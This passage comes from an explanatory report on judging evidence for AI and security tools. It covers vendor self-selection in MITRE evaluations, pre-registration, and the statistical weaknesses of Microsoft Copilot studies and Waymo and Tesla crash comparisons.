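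MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, told the magazine that taking part requires a lot of staff time. He conceded that MITRE may have made the test too hard that year, and that it had let a yearly planning forum with vendors lapse. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, which did take part, called the evaluations "vendor theater" in which companies spend heavily for publicity.

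There is only weak evidence that the three companies feared a bad result. Palo Alto Networks (2025) reported 100% detection in the previous two rounds.

Voluntary participation makes the results hard to interpret. Techzine reports that about two thirds of participants in 2024 detected less than half of the attack steps, while the average detection rate in 2025 was almost 100%. It attributes the change to weaker vendors leaving. For example, if 6 of 19 products detect everything and the other 13 detect 45%, the average is 62%. If those 13 drop out, the average rises to 100% even though no product has improved.

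The remaining scores also depend on how vendors prepare and what they count. In 2024 MITRE added harmless background activity to make the test more realistic, and some vendors responded with settings that raised an alarm about almost everything, which would overwhelm a real SOC. In 2023 three companies each advertised a score of 100%, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft reached it by counting steps that their software had recorded without raising an alert. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told SecurityWeek that a vendor claiming 100% is probably showing only flattering results, using unrealistic settings, or treating the exercise as a contest.

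Vendors still take part in some outside tests. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined PIVOT, a program run by the British testing company SE Labs. Buyers should check whether SE Labs will publish poor results and whether vendors can withdraw after seeing their own.

### What vendors can do that others cannot

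Companies have information that outside researchers would struggle to get. A security vendor sees attacks on thousands of customers as they happen and knows which version of its software each customer was running. It could also switch on a new feature for a random half of its customers and compare the two groups, which no outsider can do. Insurers know which clients lost money. One study in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* used Google's data to show that asking users to confirm a login on a device prevented 94% of attacks that began with phishing, but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person.

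Woods and Böhme, relying on academic studies, concluded in 2021 that the evidence couldn't show which security measures reduce harm. Three years later, Woods and Seymour were able to rank some measures, partly because they included industry reports.

Woods and Seymour are nevertheless wary of those reports. None had been through normal academic review, and many left out details of the method. Woods and Seymour argue that we are unlikely to see a vendor's study in which its own product fails. A company that finds a fault in someone else's product may also keep quiet, because the maker could sue for defamation.

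Woods and Seymour counter that the industry data mostly supported measures that are hard to sell. They compare this to healthcare companies publishing studies that recommend fresh air and exercise. The best-supported measures were installing patches quickly and reducing the number of ways into a network, for example by switching off unneeded services. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, clients that had tightened their systems in this way were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim, about twice the effect of the next best measure.

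That argument is fairly convincing for insurers, which make more money when their clients have fewer losses. It is weaker for other companies. BitSight, which sells security ratings, found that its own overall score predicted incidents better than anything else it examined. Companies also sell software for managing patches and finding exposed machines, so even these routine measures have sponsors. The argument doesn't help much with AI tools, because their sponsors hope for flattering results.

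### Writing a pre-registration

Pre-registration keeps the advantages of vendors' data while limiting what vendors can choose after seeing the results. The researchers put a dated plan in a public registry before they see any results. According to Wilder and Zhou, the plan mainly covers who can take part, how many participants the trial needs, which outcomes it will measure and how the researchers will estimate the effect. If the researchers want to know whether the tool helps some users more than others, they should name those groups in the plan too.

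The table below is an example for a hypothetical trial of the hospital alert-triage tool discussed earlier. Each hospital lets an outside team carry out harmless simulated attacks on its network without telling the SOC when the attacks will happen.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The tool increases the share of imitation attacks that hospital SOCs contain within one hour |
| Population | 48 hospitals with 500 to 5,000 staff and their own SOC, none of which has used an AI triage tool |
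| Intervention | Version 3.1 with default settings, which may close low-risk alerts without an analyst; the vendor logs every update |
| Comparator | The same software and number of analysts, with the AI features off |
| Assignment | After all hospitals have joined, a statistician who does not work for the vendor assigns 24 to each group at random |
| Primary outcome | Share of 20 imitation attacks per hospital contained within one hour, over six months; the people judging this do not know which hospitals have the tool |
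| Secondary outcomes | Minutes per alert; real intrusions that reach patient records |
| Harms | Real or imitation attacks that the tool or an analyst closes as false alarms |
| Sample size | 44 hospitals give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75%, if results within a hospital have a correlation of 0.1; four more allow for dropouts |
| Analysis | Compare hospitals by assigned group, whether or not analysts use the tool, and allow for the similarity of results within each hospital |
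| Reading the result | A gain of 10 points would justify the price; if the whole 95% confidence interval is below that, the report will state that the tool is not worth buying |
| Publication | The researchers publish every outcome within six months of the end; the vendor pays for the trial but cannot delay or change the report |

Each entry removes a choice that someone could make after seeing the data. If the tool does badly at one hour, for example, nobody can switch to 45 minutes or two hours without readers noticing. The entry on harms stops the vendor from reporting faster work while leaving out the attacks that its tool dismissed.

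The primary outcome is still a surrogate, because 48 hospitals would probably have too few real intrusions in six months for a useful comparison. Registering it at least prevents the vendor from claiming later that breaches were the primary outcome.

The choice of significance threshold is a matter of judgment. The sample size in the specimen assumes the usual threshold, a p-value below 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.005 for new claims about AI, because early false positives can mislead a young field. The stricter threshold would raise the number of hospitals needed from 44 to about 74, which could make the trial too expensive to run.

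Researchers may change a pre-registered plan if they have to, but they should record what they changed, when and why. They can also run unplanned analyses, as long as they label them as exploratory. An unexpected finding, such as a benefit only on night shifts, then becomes a hypothesis to test in the next trial.

### Registered reports

A pre-registration shows that a study exists, but a journal can still reject the results as dull, or the researchers may never write them up. Registered reports address this by having the journal decide before the data are collected. The researchers submit their question and methods, and reviewers can ask for changes while there is still time to make them. If the plan is good enough, the journal agrees in principle to publish the article whatever the result. After the study, reviewers check whether the researchers followed the plan and whether the conclusions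 fit the data.

According to Turner and colleagues, more than 300 journals offered this option by late 2021, but few of the major medical journals did. A vendor that agreed to it could still withdraw the article after a bad result, but the journal's editors would know. Its agreement would therefore be some evidence that it was confident in the product.

### What registration cannot fix

Researchers can register a study too late for registration to do any good. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) examined 322 trials from Cochrane reviews. Researchers had registered 225 of them, but only 74 in advance. They registered 54 after they had finished collecting data on the primary outcome, when they might already have known the result.

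Trials without advance registration tended to show larger benefits. Their odds ratios, where lower meant better, were 0.81 times those of trials registered in advance. The confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.02, so chance could explain the difference. Advance registration has since become more common, at least in some fields. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* sampled trials published in stomach and liver journals between 2017 and 2021, and found that 80% of those registered were registered in advance.

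Late registration is an even greater risk with security data, because the data often exist already. A vendor with three years of customer records could try fifty analyses, pick the most favorable one, and register it the next day as its plan. The registration date would be genuine, but it would not reveal that the vendor had already seen the results. A more convincing plan would cover only attacks in the coming months, or records that an outside organization withholds until the vendor has registered its analysis.

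Registration also can't improve a bad design. A vendor can register a weak comparator or a meaningless outcome and follow the plan perfectly. Among the highly cited industry trials of 2019 to 2022, the results favored the sponsor in 90% of those with a full public protocol and 84% of those without one, which is no clear difference. Registered observational studies are also still subject to healthy-adopter bias, because specifying a comparison in advance does not make the groups more alike.

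Registration rules also need enforcement. American law has required companies to register many drug trials and report their results since 2007, but Turner and colleagues note that the government had left more than $5 billion in possible fines uncollected. Many journals that officially require advance registration have still published trials without it. Anyone relying on a registered study should therefore check the registration date in the registry and compare the planned primary outcome with the published one.

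### Current rules for AI and security research

Machine learning conferences, where much AI research appears, did not require pre-registration when Wilder and Zhou reviewed their rules in 2025. The checklist that authors must complete for NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, did not cover it either. Wilder and Zhou proposed requiring authors to declare whether they had registered a field trial, so that reviewers could be more skeptical of unregistered trials.

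The leading academic security conferences don't generally require pre-registration. Their rules put more weight on sharing code and data, which lets others repeat an analysis but doesn't show them how many other analyses the researchers tried first. Vendors that publish reports on their own websites don't have to follow any conference's rules, though advertising law still applies to them.

Medicine already has reporting rules for trials of AI. CONSORT is a checklist of what researchers should report after a randomized trial, and SPIRIT is a checklist for the plan they write beforehand. In 2020 medical researchers published versions for AI, CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI. As *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes them, CONSORT-AI adds 14 items, such as the version of the algorithm and how people and the AI worked together. SPIRIT-AI asks researchers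 to state in advance what the system is for, what data it will receive, how people will interact with it, and how they will handle updates.

Without such details, a hospital can't tell whether the tool in a trial closed alerts itself or only advised an analyst. But a complete checklist doesn't guarantee that the trial was good.

The 2026 guidelines recommend that researchers testing AI outside medicine also publish a completed CONSORT-AI or SPIRIT-AI checklist. Both checklists assume a medical setting and an intervention that stays much the same during the trial, whereas a security vendor may change its model several times in six months. In the specimen trial, the researchers would need to decide in advance whether to freeze version 3.1 or test the tool with its updates. Freezing it would give a clear result for that version, but customers may no longer be able to buy it. If the researchers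 allowed updates, they would be testing the service that hospitals would receive, but nobody could attribute the result to one version.

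## Getting more from observational data

Healthy-adopter bias can distort even a registered study, but researchers can reduce it by comparing buyers with similar non-buyers, and by comparing how much each group changed rather than their final results. Microsoft used both methods to study Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security analysts, which summarizes incidents, explains malicious scripts and suggests responses.

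### Matching adopters with similar organizations

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) examines whether SOCs resolved incidents faster after adopting Copilot. The three researchers, all Microsoft employees, used records that Microsoft's security software had collected over 180 days from March 2024. They measured the time from when an analyst first opened an incident, a bundle of related alerts, to when someone marked it as resolved.

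The first step was matching each adopter with a similar non-adopter. Exact matches are rare, because a Danish bank with a given set of software licences may be the only one of its kind. The researchers therefore calculated a propensity score for each organization, the estimated probability that an organization like it would adopt Copilot. They based it on industry, country, type of customer and the number of licences for each Microsoft security product. They then paired each adopter with the non-adopter whose score was closest.

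They also dropped adopters that had run Copilot fewer than 200 times, and organizations with fewer than 15 incidents before or after adoption. That left 89 adopters, 88 non-adopters (two adopters shared a match) and 95,522 incidents.

Matching makes groups alike only in the characteristics that go into the score. This score did not include the number of analysts, their skill, or how fast the team had been working. Adopters started out slower, at 58 minutes per incident against 53 for the comparison group.

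### Difference-in-differences

The second step deals with lasting differences of that kind. Difference-in-differences uses the change among non-adopters to estimate how the adopters would have changed without the tool. Non-adopters went from 53 minutes to 52 by the third month, so without Copilot the adopters should have gone from 58 minutes to

58 × 52 / 53 = 56.9 minutes.

Bono and colleagues estimate that Copilot adopters were 30.13% faster than this, which implies about 40 minutes. They don't publish the 40-minute figure, and their model also adjusts for factors such as incident severity. They compare percentage changes because a harder month should slow everyone in proportion. If a team that needs 10 minutes slows to 12, one that needs 100 should slow to 120, not 102.

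A team that has always had better staff doesn't bias this comparison, because it was better staffed before adoption too. But the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tool both groups would have changed by the same proportion. Nobody can observe how the adopters would have changed without it. Researchers can make the assumption more believable by showing that the two groups moved together for several months before adoption, but Bono and colleagues treat the time before adoption as a single period and don't show whether they did.

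The assumption could fail if adopters bought Copilot during an unusually slow period and would have recovered anyway. If their times would have fallen to 52 minutes without it, like everyone else's, the reduction due to Copilot would be about 23% instead of 30%. The researchers also give the example of a SOC whose budget has just grown, so it adopts Copilot and hires more analysts at the same time.

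### One significant month out of three

The 30.13% is the last of three estimates. The intervals below follow from the published standard errors.

| Time since adoption | Change in resolution time | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 3.0% longer | 20% shorter to 33% longer | 0.82 |
| Second month | 12.9% shorter | 34% shorter to 15% longer | 0.40 |
| Third month and later | 30.1% shorter | 51% shorter to under 1% shorter | 0.049 |

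The model works with logarithms, so the interval has to be calculated on that scale and then converted. A 30.13% reduction leaves 0.6987 of the original time, and the logarithm of 0.6987 is −0.359. The standard error is 0.181, which gives

−0.359 ± 1.96 × 0.181 = −0.713 to −0.005.

Converting back gives between 0.49 and 0.995 of the original time, a reduction of from 51% to under 1%. So the data are compatible with the tool halving the time or barely changing it.

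Making three estimates also gives three chances of a lucky result. A simple correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which turns 0.049 into 0.15. This is a little too strict, because the three estimates are not independent (they share the same "before" period) and teams plausibly need time to learn a new tool. But the researchers do not say they chose the third month in advance. The third-month estimate also leaves out organizations that adopted near the end of the 180 days, so part of the apparent improvement could come from early adopters being keener.

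When the researchers varied their method in five ways, the estimate stayed between 22.6% and 31.8%. Only one of the five estimates had a p-value below 0.05.

### The 12-hour cut-off and the missing fixed effects

The study counts only incidents that a team resolved within 12 hours, which the researchers justify by saying that longer ones depend on things Copilot can't affect, such as shift changes. But resolution time is also the outcome, and dropping cases according to their outcome can distort an average. Suppose a team resolves eight incidents in one hour each and two hard ones in ten hours each, for an average of 2.8 hours. If a new tool slows the team to fourteen hours on each hard incident, both drop out of the data and the average falls to one hour. The cutoff can also hide a benefit. If a tool cuts a hard incident from twenty hours to ten, that incident now enters the data and can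 raise the average.

Raising the limit to two days gave a reduction of 31.8% (p = 0.064), so the limit probably didn't create the result. Incidents longer than two days are still missing, and they may well be the ones that cost the most.

The main model also lacks organization fixed effects, which give each organization its own starting level. Without them, a change in each organization's share of the incidents can look like a change in speed. Suppose one adopter takes 30 minutes per incident and another takes 90, and each has 100 incidents before adoption, so the average is 60 minutes. If the faster one has 300 incidents after adoption and the slower one still has 100, the average falls to 45 minutes even though neither has become faster.

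Bono and colleagues say most organizations had too few incidents for fixed effects. When they used fixed effects on organizations with at least 100 incidents both before and after adoption, the reduction was 33.7% (p = 0.039). This is the most reassuring result in the paper, although it applies only to organizations with many incidents.

Even a correct estimate may not apply to the next customer. The researchers point out that every organization faces the same price, so those that expect the most benefit will buy first. The estimate would therefore "overstate the average productivity impact of Copilot for non-adopters".

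Microsoft's marketing material leaves all this out and states that organizations using Copilot "report" a 30% reduction. Microsoft's researchers estimated that figure from software records, not from customer reports.

### What the follow-up changed

*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) used larger samples and four new outcomes: the number of alerts per incident, the chance that someone reopens a closed incident, the time to classify an alert about leaking data, and the time to resolve conflicting device settings. All four improved among adopters, and the marketing material gives the reduction in alerts per incident as 23%.

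Counting reopened incidents is also useful. If analysts were faster only because they closed incidents carelessly, more incidents should need reopening. This check misses real attacks that the team dismissed and never noticed again.

Two of the four analyses included organization fixed effects, and some of the main results weakened when the data were filtered differently. More data narrowed the intervals but did not solve the problem that adopters choose to adopt and may differ from non-adopters. The paper repeats the warning that such unobserved differences prevent a causal conclusion.

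The choice of comparison can matter more than the amount of data. *Diviner* (2026) describes an AI agent that looks for the causes of failures in large computer systems. Across several thousand incidents, the typical time from detection to fix was about a third as long when people used the agent as when they didn't. But when the researchers compared groups of teams before and after specialized workflows became available, groups without custom set-up took only 0% to 10% less time afterward. The two comparisons cover different teams, so bias doesn't explain the whole gap, but a buyer who saw only the first would expect far too large an improvement.

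### Eighteen studies of security measures

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, a review by Woods and Seymour, summarizes what comparisons of this kind show about security measures in general. They included only studies of real systems facing real attackers, with an outcome that matters to the whole organization. They extracted 128 variables from the eighteen studies that qualified. Because the studies measured different things, the reviewers didn't pool the numbers and instead looked for security measures that repeatedly ranked near the top.

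Reducing the number of ways into a network came first, and fast patching second. Several of the figures come from insurers:

- Clients of the insurer Coalition that ran software its maker no longer supports were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim.
- Coalition clients with even one unfixed critical flaw were 33% more likely to claim.
- In the insurance broker Marsh's data, strict control of administrator accounts went with 2.92 times fewer claims, monitoring of laptops and servers with 2.23 times fewer, and staff training with 1.76 times fewer.

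The designs behind these rankings are mostly weaker than Microsoft's. The most common design compares firms that have a measure with firms that don't, at one point in time. It doesn't match firms on propensity scores or examine trends before adoption, so healthy-adopter bias could affect the whole list. Agreement between studies is also weaker evidence than it seems if they share data. For example, two of the studies that ranked patching second used scans of clients' networks by different companies, but both tested the scans against Marsh's claims data.

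Woods and Seymour reply that people can take the worry about correlation too far. They consider the evidence a reliable guide when a measure does well in study after study and engineers understand why it should work. This is reasonable for closing an unused entry point, since an intruder can no longer get in that way. The argument is weaker for an AI tool whose effect depends on how analysts respond to it. The review found few estimates for specific products and does not support any particular type of monitoring, although AI-driven insights had the strongest link with cheaper breaches among the four types in IBM's data.

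### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims depend less than survey answers on how closely a firm watches its network. Insurers also know about every client, including those that had no incident, so they can calculate how often losses happen, which IBM cannot.

Insurance claims data can still be confounded. The insurer At-Bay found that 0.19% of clients running Microsoft's Exchange email software filed claims, compared with 0.14% of those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% of those using Google's. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is 12 claims per 10,000 firms. The email systems may explain some of that gap, but firms that still run their own mail servers may also have other old equipment, and firms that choose Google may be smaller or newer.

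Insurers may also refuse the worst-protected applicants, which leaves fewer differences among clients to study. Applicants who describe their own security have a reason to exaggerate it. Coalition sometimes resolves an incident without a formal claim, so a client that calls for help early can appear to have had no loss.

### Driverless cars: the strongest case

Driverless cars give the best observational evidence that an AI system prevents harm. Crashes are frequent, governments record them, and Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes so that others can recalculate its crash rate. The car also drives every mile itself, so the results aren't skewed by people using the system only on easy stretches of road.

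Waymo builds its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. By the end of June 2026, its cars had been in 82% fewer crashes with any injury than this benchmark predicts. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an earlier Waymo study had found 80% fewer after 7.1 million miles. The estimate has changed little while the mileage has grown 38-fold, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

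The better-known figure, a 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes, rests on about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere between 85% and 99%. Waymo also classifies a crash as serious only after it has obtained the police report, and some reports arrive late. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%. Waymo doesn't give a separate figure for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles.

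#### What counts as a crash

Until a rule change in 2025, companies with driverless cars had to report far smaller crashes than human drivers do. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how the insurers' institute dealt with this. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (*Rise of the machines*, 2026) read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Of those crashes, 64 involved Waymo's cars without a driver, in about 50 million miles.

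If the same 22% applied to those cars, the 64 crashes would have come from about 290 reports. Counting all of them would give 5.8 crashes per million miles, over 40% more than the human rate of 4.06. Counting only the police-reportable ones gives 1.28, which is 68% below the human rate, so the cars look safer than human drivers only under the narrower definition.

The researchers may have misjudged some crashes, since they knew they were reading about driverless cars and didn't judge human crashes in the same way. But Waymo's true rate would match the human rate only if they had wrongly excluded about 140 crashes, or 60% of those they left out, which seems very unlikely.

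Waymo faces the opposite problem with injuries, because an estimated 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. It raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

#### Denominators and road types

A company counts every crash that one of its vehicles is in, so its crash rate should be compared with the national rate of crashed vehicles, not the rate of crashes. Police reported 5.9 million crashes in the United States in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing a company's rate with 1.9 would make an average fleet look 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

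Some differences remain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate during the institute's study, account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The results therefore can't be extended to freeways, or to snow, which is rare in the cities studied. Waymo also can't match for time of day, which matters because crash rates are higher late at night.

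The Inquirer also points out that Waymo's cars often drive empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag deploys are also down by 82%. This is a good check because the suspected bias can't affect how often airbags deploy.

Comparing types of crash can also help test whether a reduction is real. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. A careful driver can prevent most crashes of the first kind but fewer of the second. Even if the whole 40% came from a flaw in the comparison, correcting the first figure for the same flaw would leave a reduction of 85% (0.09 / 0.60 = 0.15).

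#### Who did the analysis

The institute's researchers have no stake in Waymo, though they relied on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied. They found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure of 82%. The two analyses differ more in San Francisco, where the institute found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo found 90% fewer injury crashes. Part of that gap must come from measuring different outcomes, and part may come from the weight Waymo gives to busier neighborhoods. In Austin, the institute found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, based on few crashes.

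Insurance claims provide a separate source of data. Waymo (2024) reports a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with people driving 2018 to 2021 models, which have features such as automatic braking. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

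### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla's main product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and take over when necessary. The driver decides when to switch it on, so any comparison of miles with and without it is subject to selection bias. If people turn it off in heavy rain or confusing roadworks, the riskiest miles count as manual driving. A safe record is also partly due to the driver's supervision.

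Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, compares FSD with Teslas that people drive themselves with active safety features switched on. It finds 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD, depending on the type of road. The comparison does not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or difficulty, and Tesla describes the results as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

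Tesla has made bolder public claims, with executives describing FSD as up to ten times safer than a human driver. Those claims compare FSD with the average American vehicle. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports Tesla's figures of one major collision per 660,000 miles for American drivers overall and one per 2.2 million miles for manually driven Teslas with active safety. So Teslas are already 3.3 times better than the average without FSD. If FSD is seven times better than the average, as Tesla has also claimed, it is only about twice as good as a person driving the same kind of car.

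Even the 3.3 is doubtful. In a June 2026 letter to the federal road-safety regulator, two senators complained that Tesla counts its own crashes when an airbag deploys but counts other drivers' crashes when a vehicle is towed away (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tow-away crashes include many milder ones, which makes other drivers look worse. Tesla argues that they are the closest match in the government's data, but the senators point out that the government also has a category for airbag deployments.

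The senators also object that Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if FSD was on within five seconds of the crash, while the regulator uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before impact, Tesla doesn't count that crash against FSD. Severe crashes can also destroy the equipment that reports them. Because this can happen in any Tesla, it probably distorts comparisons between Teslas less than comparisons with other cars.

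Another problem is that the government's data don't separate highways from other roads the way Tesla's do. Tesla split the national average using the proportions in its own manually driven fleet, so its "U.S. average" for city streets depends partly on Tesla's own data. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* dismisses the whole report as "marketing puffery". That is fair for the comparison with the average car, but too harsh for the comparison between Teslas, which at least holds the make of car constant.

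Critics can make the same mistakes. Fortune (2026) reported in February that humans were four times safer than Tesla's robotaxis, a separate and much smaller service. One of the crashes was a 2 mph collision with an SUV during a right turn. A human driver might never report such a crash, though Tesla later added that someone had gone to hospital. IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't reliably calculate crash rates for other fleets.

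| Comparison | Roads | What counts | Who did the analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and human drivers, 271 million miles | Surface streets | Crashes with any injury, corrected for unreported ones | Waymo | 82% fewer |
| Waymo and human drivers, 50 million miles | No driverless freeway miles | Crashes that people would report to the police | Teoh and colleagues | 68% fewer |
| Waymo and newer human-driven cars, 25 million miles | Waymo's service areas | Injury claims | Swiss Re and Waymo | 90% fewer |
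| FSD and manually driven Teslas with active safety | Separate figures for each road type | Major collisions | Tesla | 40% to 69% fewer |
| FSD and the average American vehicle | All roads | Airbag deployments for Tesla, towed vehicles for the rest | Tesla | About seven times fewer, by Tesla's claim |

Alvarez (2026), in *Europe*, reports Tesla's newest claim, of 5.2 times fewer collisions than manual driving over 65 million kilometers in five European countries. Drivers there also choose when to use the system, so more kilometers won't remove the selection problem.

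### A checklist for observational estimates

An observational estimate deserves more trust the more of these conditions it meets.

- The comparison group faces the same risks at the same time, such as the same roads or the same kinds of attackers, and uses equipment of a similar age.
- The researchers show several periods before adoption in which both groups changed in the same way.
- They include everyone who adopted the tool, however little they used it, and do not drop cases because of how they turned out.
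- Both groups' events meet the same definition, come from equally complete records, and are divided by the same unit.
- The users can't switch the tool off just before things get difficult, or the study counts those cases against the tool anyway.
- The whole confidence interval, after allowing for the number of tests, lies in a range that would matter to a buyer.
- The estimate survives reasonable changes of method, including fixed effects for each organization where the data allow.
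- Negative controls show no effect, and the E-value is larger than any known difference between the groups could account for.
- The benefit is largest where the tool has most control over the outcome.
- Someone with no stake in the answer has reached a similar result, preferably from data that the seller did not supply.

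## Running and reading a randomized trial

Microsoft's study of live SOCs could not rule out that Copilot's buyers would have become faster anyway. Randomly assigning the tool removes that doubt. But the result still depends on choices researchers make before the trial starts, and bad choices can make a randomized trial as misleading as a survey.

### What to randomize

Researchers can randomize by alert, analyst, team or organization. Randomizing by alert gives the most data, and because each analyst handles some alerts with the AI tool and others without it, differences in skill cancel out. But the tool can then also affect the alerts handled without it. If it saves an analyst an hour a day and she spends that hour on those alerts, results improve for both sets and the comparison understates the tool's benefit.

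Randomizing whole teams avoids most of this spillover. The drawback is that analysts in one team share a manager, software and attackers, so ten of them provide less information than ten analysts from different teams. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of analysts per team and ρ is the correlation between results within a team. If colleagues are no more alike than strangers, ρ is 0, and if their results are identical, it is 1. With ten analysts per team and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so a trial that needed 100 analysts now needs 190.

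The 44 hospitals in the specimen pre-registration also come from this formula. Detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of attacks contained would take about 149 unrelated attacks per group. With 20 attacks per hospital and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, which raises the requirement to about 432 attacks, or 22 hospitals, per group. Doubling the attacks on each hospital would only reduce the total from 44 hospitals to 38, because the extra attacks mostly test the same people again.

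### Rolling a tool out in steps

Managers may refuse to leave half their sites without a tool they have already bought. In a stepped rollout, every site gets the tool, but in a random order. Suppose 40 hospitals install an ineffective tool, ten hospitals at a time, while attacks increase everywhere.

| Quarter | Hospitals with the tool | Hospitals without it | Incidents per hospital, with or without the tool |
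|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 | 11 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| 4 | 30 | 10 | 13 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 14 |

Over the whole period, hospitals average 13 incidents a quarter with the tool and 11 without it. The useless tool seems to do harm because most of the quarters with it come late, when incidents are more frequent, so the analysis has to compare hospitals within the same quarter, where the difference is zero. By the fifth quarter every hospital has the tool and none is left for comparison, so a stepped rollout can't show whether a benefit lasts.

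### The comparator, blinding and the outcome

The control group should work as it would if nobody had bought the tool. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security Whitepaper*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested Microsoft's Copilot on 147 security professionals. Both groups had Microsoft's Defender software, but only one had Copilot. The professionals had none of their usual tools, and many use dozens. The trial therefore measured how much Copilot helps people who have only Defender, and the benefit may be smaller for a team with its own scripts and search tools.

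Analysts, unlike patients in a placebo trial, can nearly always tell which group they are in, and those with the AI may work harder because it is new. Researchers can still blind the graders by removing anything from the work that identifies the group.

A trial also needs an outcome that would reveal harm. The professionals in the Copilot trial wrote a summary of an attack, and those with Copilot could paste in Copilot's own summary. A language model then checked each summary for 15 key facts and found 49% more of them in the Copilot group's summaries. Nobody asked the model to look for unsupported claims, so a summary with seven true facts and three invented ones would have received the same content score as one with only the seven true facts.

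### How many organizations a trial needs

Because serious breaches are rare, a trial that counts them has to be very large. With two groups of equal size, the number of organizations in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the yearly risk without the tool and p₂ the risk with it. The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

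The formula gives about 10,800 organizations per group if the tool lowers the risk from 2% to 1.5%, and about 900 if it lowers the risk from 20% to 15%. The tool prevents a quarter of breaches in both cases, and the expected number of breaches is also similar, at 216 and 162 in the two groups of the larger trial and 180 and 135 in the smaller. A trial's ability to detect an effect depends more on the number of breaches than on the number of organizations. Researchers can therefore recruit far fewer organizations if they choose ones at high risk, although the result may not hold for others, or if they measure a more frequent outcome, usually a surrogate.

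A less obvious fault of a trial that is too small is that its significant results tend to exaggerate the tool's benefit. With 900 organizations per group and a true fall in risk from 2% to 1.5%, the result is significant only if the observed risk falls by at least 1.2 percentage points or so, about 2.4 times the true fall. If vendors publish only significant results from small trials, nearly all the published effects will be too large.

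### Keeping people in their assigned groups

Some analysts who get an AI tool will ignore it, and some in the control group will find another one. Comparing users with non-users would bring back healthy-adopter bias, the kind seen among the men on placebo in the Coronary Drug Project. The main analysis should instead keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, which medical researchers call intention-to-treat analysis. This estimates the effect of giving people the tool, and the calculation from the voucher lottery can then estimate the effect of using it.

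Dropping people because of their results can also unbalance the groups. Edelman and colleagues excluded anyone who scored worse than random guessing. In a companion trial with 149 security novices, they found that Copilot users answered 35% more questions correctly. Edelman (2024), in *Selected Copilot Experiments*, gives 44% for what appears to be the same trial. The whitepaper says the researchers had changed their data-cleaning rules since an earlier draft, which may explain the difference. A buyer can't tell which figure to use, a problem the researchers could have avoided by fixing the rules in advance.

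### Microsoft's phishing trial

Phishing emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files. Employees of a large company may report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless. Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts these emails. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it.

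Bono, who works for Microsoft, recruited 167 outside analysts and randomly assigned them to three groups. The 52 in the control group received 25 emails in random order. Another 56 first saw the emails that an AI agent had classified as malicious, along with the agent's verdicts and reasons. The remaining 59, the blind group, saw the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI was involved. The blind group is useful because it separates the effect of sorting the queue from the effect of seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons.

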